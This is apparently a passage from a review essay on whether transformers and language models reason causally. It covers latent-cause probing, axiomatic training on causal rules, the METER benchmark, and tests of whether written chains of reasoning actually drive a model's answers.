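*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) traced a mechanism in more detail, using transformers with only 4,051 parameters. Each item in the training data had three symbols in random order, one for a cause and one for each of its two effects. Suppose each effect matches its cause 80% of the time. After seeing one effect, a good predictor gives an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that the cause matches it. If the second effect agrees with the first, the odds rise to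 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. For one set of symbols, the researchers never trained the transformers to predict the cause from both effects. The transformers still became more confident when the effects agreed, though by less than Bayes' rule requires.

The researchers then found a direction in the activations that represented the belief about the cause. Pushing the activations along it changed the model's predictions about both the cause and the effect it had not yet seen, in nearly the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. In the example, raising the belief about the cause from 80% to 94% should raise the forecast for the other effect from 68% to 76%. This is much better evidence that the model uses the representation than a probe alone would provide.

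However, these transformers learned only from observations. A chain that runs from one effect through the "cause" to the other effect could produce the same data. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that the models could not recover the variable's exact causal role. They found sound reasoning about a hidden variable, which falls short of knowing the direction of causation. They also say that the results don't transfer directly to large models.

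One criticism of earlier studies is that they confuse causal processes inside a model with those that produced its data. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), each symbol depends on another at a fixed earlier position, so a model that learns which positions to look at will match the causal structure by design. A related doubt applies to *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), which derives causal graphs from the links between moves inside models trained on chess and Othello games. The models tended to produce legal moves when these links showed a clear structure and illegal ones when they did not, but this is an association, as is the result of a successful probe.

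*Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, by Math and Lienhart, extracts causal graphs from models trained on sequences of events, such as fault records from vehicles. It uses the models to estimate which events are independent given others, and a separate procedure builds a graph from the results. As with the PC algorithm, several graphs can fit the same independences, so choosing one requires extra assumptions.

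### Teaching the rules themselves

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a 67-million-parameter transformer on examples of two causal rules. One is that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The other, d-separation, determines from a graph which variables are independent when others are held fixed. The transformer started with no knowledge of language, so it could not recall causal facts.

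The model trained on chains of three to six variables and could apply the rules to chains of up to 15 and to graphs with branches. But a model trained only on chains whose arrows all pointed forward failed when the graph had branches or some arrows were reversed, although it could handle longer chains of the same kind. Adding chains with randomly reversed arrows to the training data largely solved this.

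The same examples helped Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about d-separation in the CLEAR benchmark rose from 30% to 70%, but 30% is worse than guessing, so some of the gain may come from learning how to answer. Its F1 score on Corr2Cause doubled to about 37, which beat GPT-4's 29 but is far below what later models achieve with instructions. The study shows that a transformer can learn causal rules from text and use them on larger problems, but not that large models learn these rules from ordinary text.

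### When a probe and the answer disagree

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) probed eight language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 80 CLadder questions that contradict common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models had to answer yes or no immediately, and got 35–53% right. Yet a probe trained on questions that agreed with common sense recovered the correct answer from the activations at least 97% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that a model that answers wrongly may still have the right answer internally.

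The probe's score is suspiciously high for the smallest model. GPT-4 got more than a third of CLadder's questions wrong in 2023, so a model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have worked out nearly all of these. The probe may be detecting something simpler, such as which direction of effect the question describes. Ding and Zhang report controls meant to rule out explanations based on wording.

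Their interventions gave mixed results. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the direction that separated questions from their reversed versions erased 96% of the difference between the model's responses to the two versions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. That test used 30 pairs of questions in which common sense and the evidence agreed. Pushing the activations along the direction hardly changed the answers to questions that contradicted common sense. Replacing all the activations at the final position in a late layer with those from a matched question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but this also copies whatever answer the model was about to give to the matched question. The model seems to use the direction for something, but there is only weak evidence that it has worked out the right answer and fails to express it.

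### Three kinds of question about one passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a benchmark with a study of models' internals. The benchmark has 4,145 passages, each with three five-option multiple-choice questions: what caused an event, what would happen after a new action, and what would have happened if something had been different. Using the same passage for all three questions removes differences in subject and length. The first question, the lowest level, requires finding a cause in the text, which differs from association in Pearl's sense.

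| | Cause in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The human figures come from five students who answered questions about 100 passages. These figures suggest that the harder questions are usually clear, although Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and answers before people edited them. Using a larger model improved results much more on interventions and counterfactuals than on finding a stated cause.

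Each wrong option represents a particular kind of mistake. When asked for a cause, models often chose a true but irrelevant fact. If a car crashed because its brakes failed, a model might choose the fact that the car was on Main Street. Irrelevant facts accounted for 46% of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes about causes but only 16% of its mistakes on counterfactuals. Half of its counterfactual mistakes were claims that the passage did not support, and another quarter contradicted the passage or the question.

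These shares make the change look larger than it was. Irrelevant facts still distracted the model on the harder questions. The number it chose rose slightly, from about 190 to 230, while the number of unsupported claims rose from about 120 to 700. Unsupported claims are also harder to spot on these questions, because the passage doesn't state the right answer either.

Li and colleagues marked the relevant evidence in 500 passages and measured how strongly it influenced the chosen option inside three small models. In Qwen3-4B, the evidence had more influence on questions about causes than on questions about interventions or counterfactuals. When the model got a cause wrong, the evidence had less influence than usual and irrelevant text had more. The researchers think models rely more on their general knowledge for interventions and counterfactuals.

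They tested this by blocking the direct connection from the evidence to the answer options in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on questions about causes fell from 82.7% to 57.9%, but accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model uses that connection to find stated causes. The result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the evidence on harder questions, because the information could still reach the answer through the words of the question.

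Another experiment casts doubt on their explanation. When the researchers repeated the relevant evidence in the prompt, accuracy on counterfactuals rose by only 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in the three small models, and the models chose more options that reversed cause and effect. If overlooking the evidence were the main problem, repeating it should have helped more. Li and colleagues could not examine the activations of GPT-5 or Gemini, because the developers don't give outsiders access to them.

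### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

A model can write a chain of reasoning after it has in effect settled on an answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested for this by treating the instruction, the reasoning and the answer as variables in a causal graph. They replaced the model's written steps with random ones and checked whether its accuracy fell. In a separate test, they kept the steps but added a misleading hint to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Ideally, the answer depends on the steps and is unaffected by the hint.

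The tasks were mathematics and logic, with no causal questions. Here is the effect of replacing the steps on two of the models:

| Correct answers | GPT-4, own steps | GPT-4, random steps | DeepSeek-R1, own steps | DeepSeek-R1, random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding nine-digit numbers | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 27.8% |
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | 81.6% | 4.0% | 99.0% | 65.2% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 70.8% | 62.6% | 89.3% | 79.3% |
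| LogiQA (logic) | 68.8% | 68.3% | 80.7% | 74.0% |

GPT-4 evidently needed its written steps for multiplication but not for addition. Across five ordinary models and six tasks, 30% of cases fitted the ideal pattern, compared with 63% for five reasoning models. Three of the reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions and averaged 50%. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 itself and QwQ-32B, were trained with reinforcement learning and averaged 83%.

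Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes reasoning more causal, but their training experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to. After such training, Qwen2.5-3B fitted the ideal pattern on four tasks instead of one, but random steps reduced its accuracy by about as much as before. The training mainly changed the effect of the hint, which was already small. On LogiQA, the hint reduced accuracy by 3.1% before training and 1.9% after, and this difference was enough to make the effect statistically insignificant and change the classification.

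The ideal pattern is also not always the best behaviour. A model that detects nonsense in its working and solves the problem again will give the right answer, but this counts in the test as evidence that its reasoning doesn't matter. DeepSeek-R1 did poorly on addition with random steps, which shows that it relied on those steps and failed to correct them.

DeepSeek-R1 writes a long private draft before its final steps. Replacing the draft while keeping the steps lowered its multiplication accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.8%. This doesn't show that the draft is useless, because the steps are a mediator between the draft and the answer, and holding them fixed removes any effect the draft has through them.

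### What a correct derivation establishes

Suppose a model solves the hospital problem by adjusting for severity and writing 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A reader can check that the result follows from the graph and the recovery rates. If the problem is new, the model has also shown that it can produce a suitable method, which takes more than recalling a causal fact. Someone who only needs this answer can rely on a valid derivation from sound premises, however the model arrived at it.

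The derivation does not show that the graph is right. If the treatment affected severity, rather than severity affecting the treatment, the same calculation would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure. One correct derivation also does not show that the model will choose the right method next time, or that its answer came from the steps it wrote.

We could test the last point by changing the 0.50 in the working to 0.40 and letting the model finish. An answer of 0.30 would show that it used the written figure. An answer of 0.20 would be ambiguous, since the model might have computed the answer without using the written figure or corrected it.

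Sun and colleagues ran the closest test on causal questions, using Corr2Cause. When they replaced the written graph, Qwen3.5-27B usually changed its answer. But they had hidden the original question, so the model had to use the graph. The test therefore doesn't show how much the model would rely on its own written reasoning if it could also see the question.
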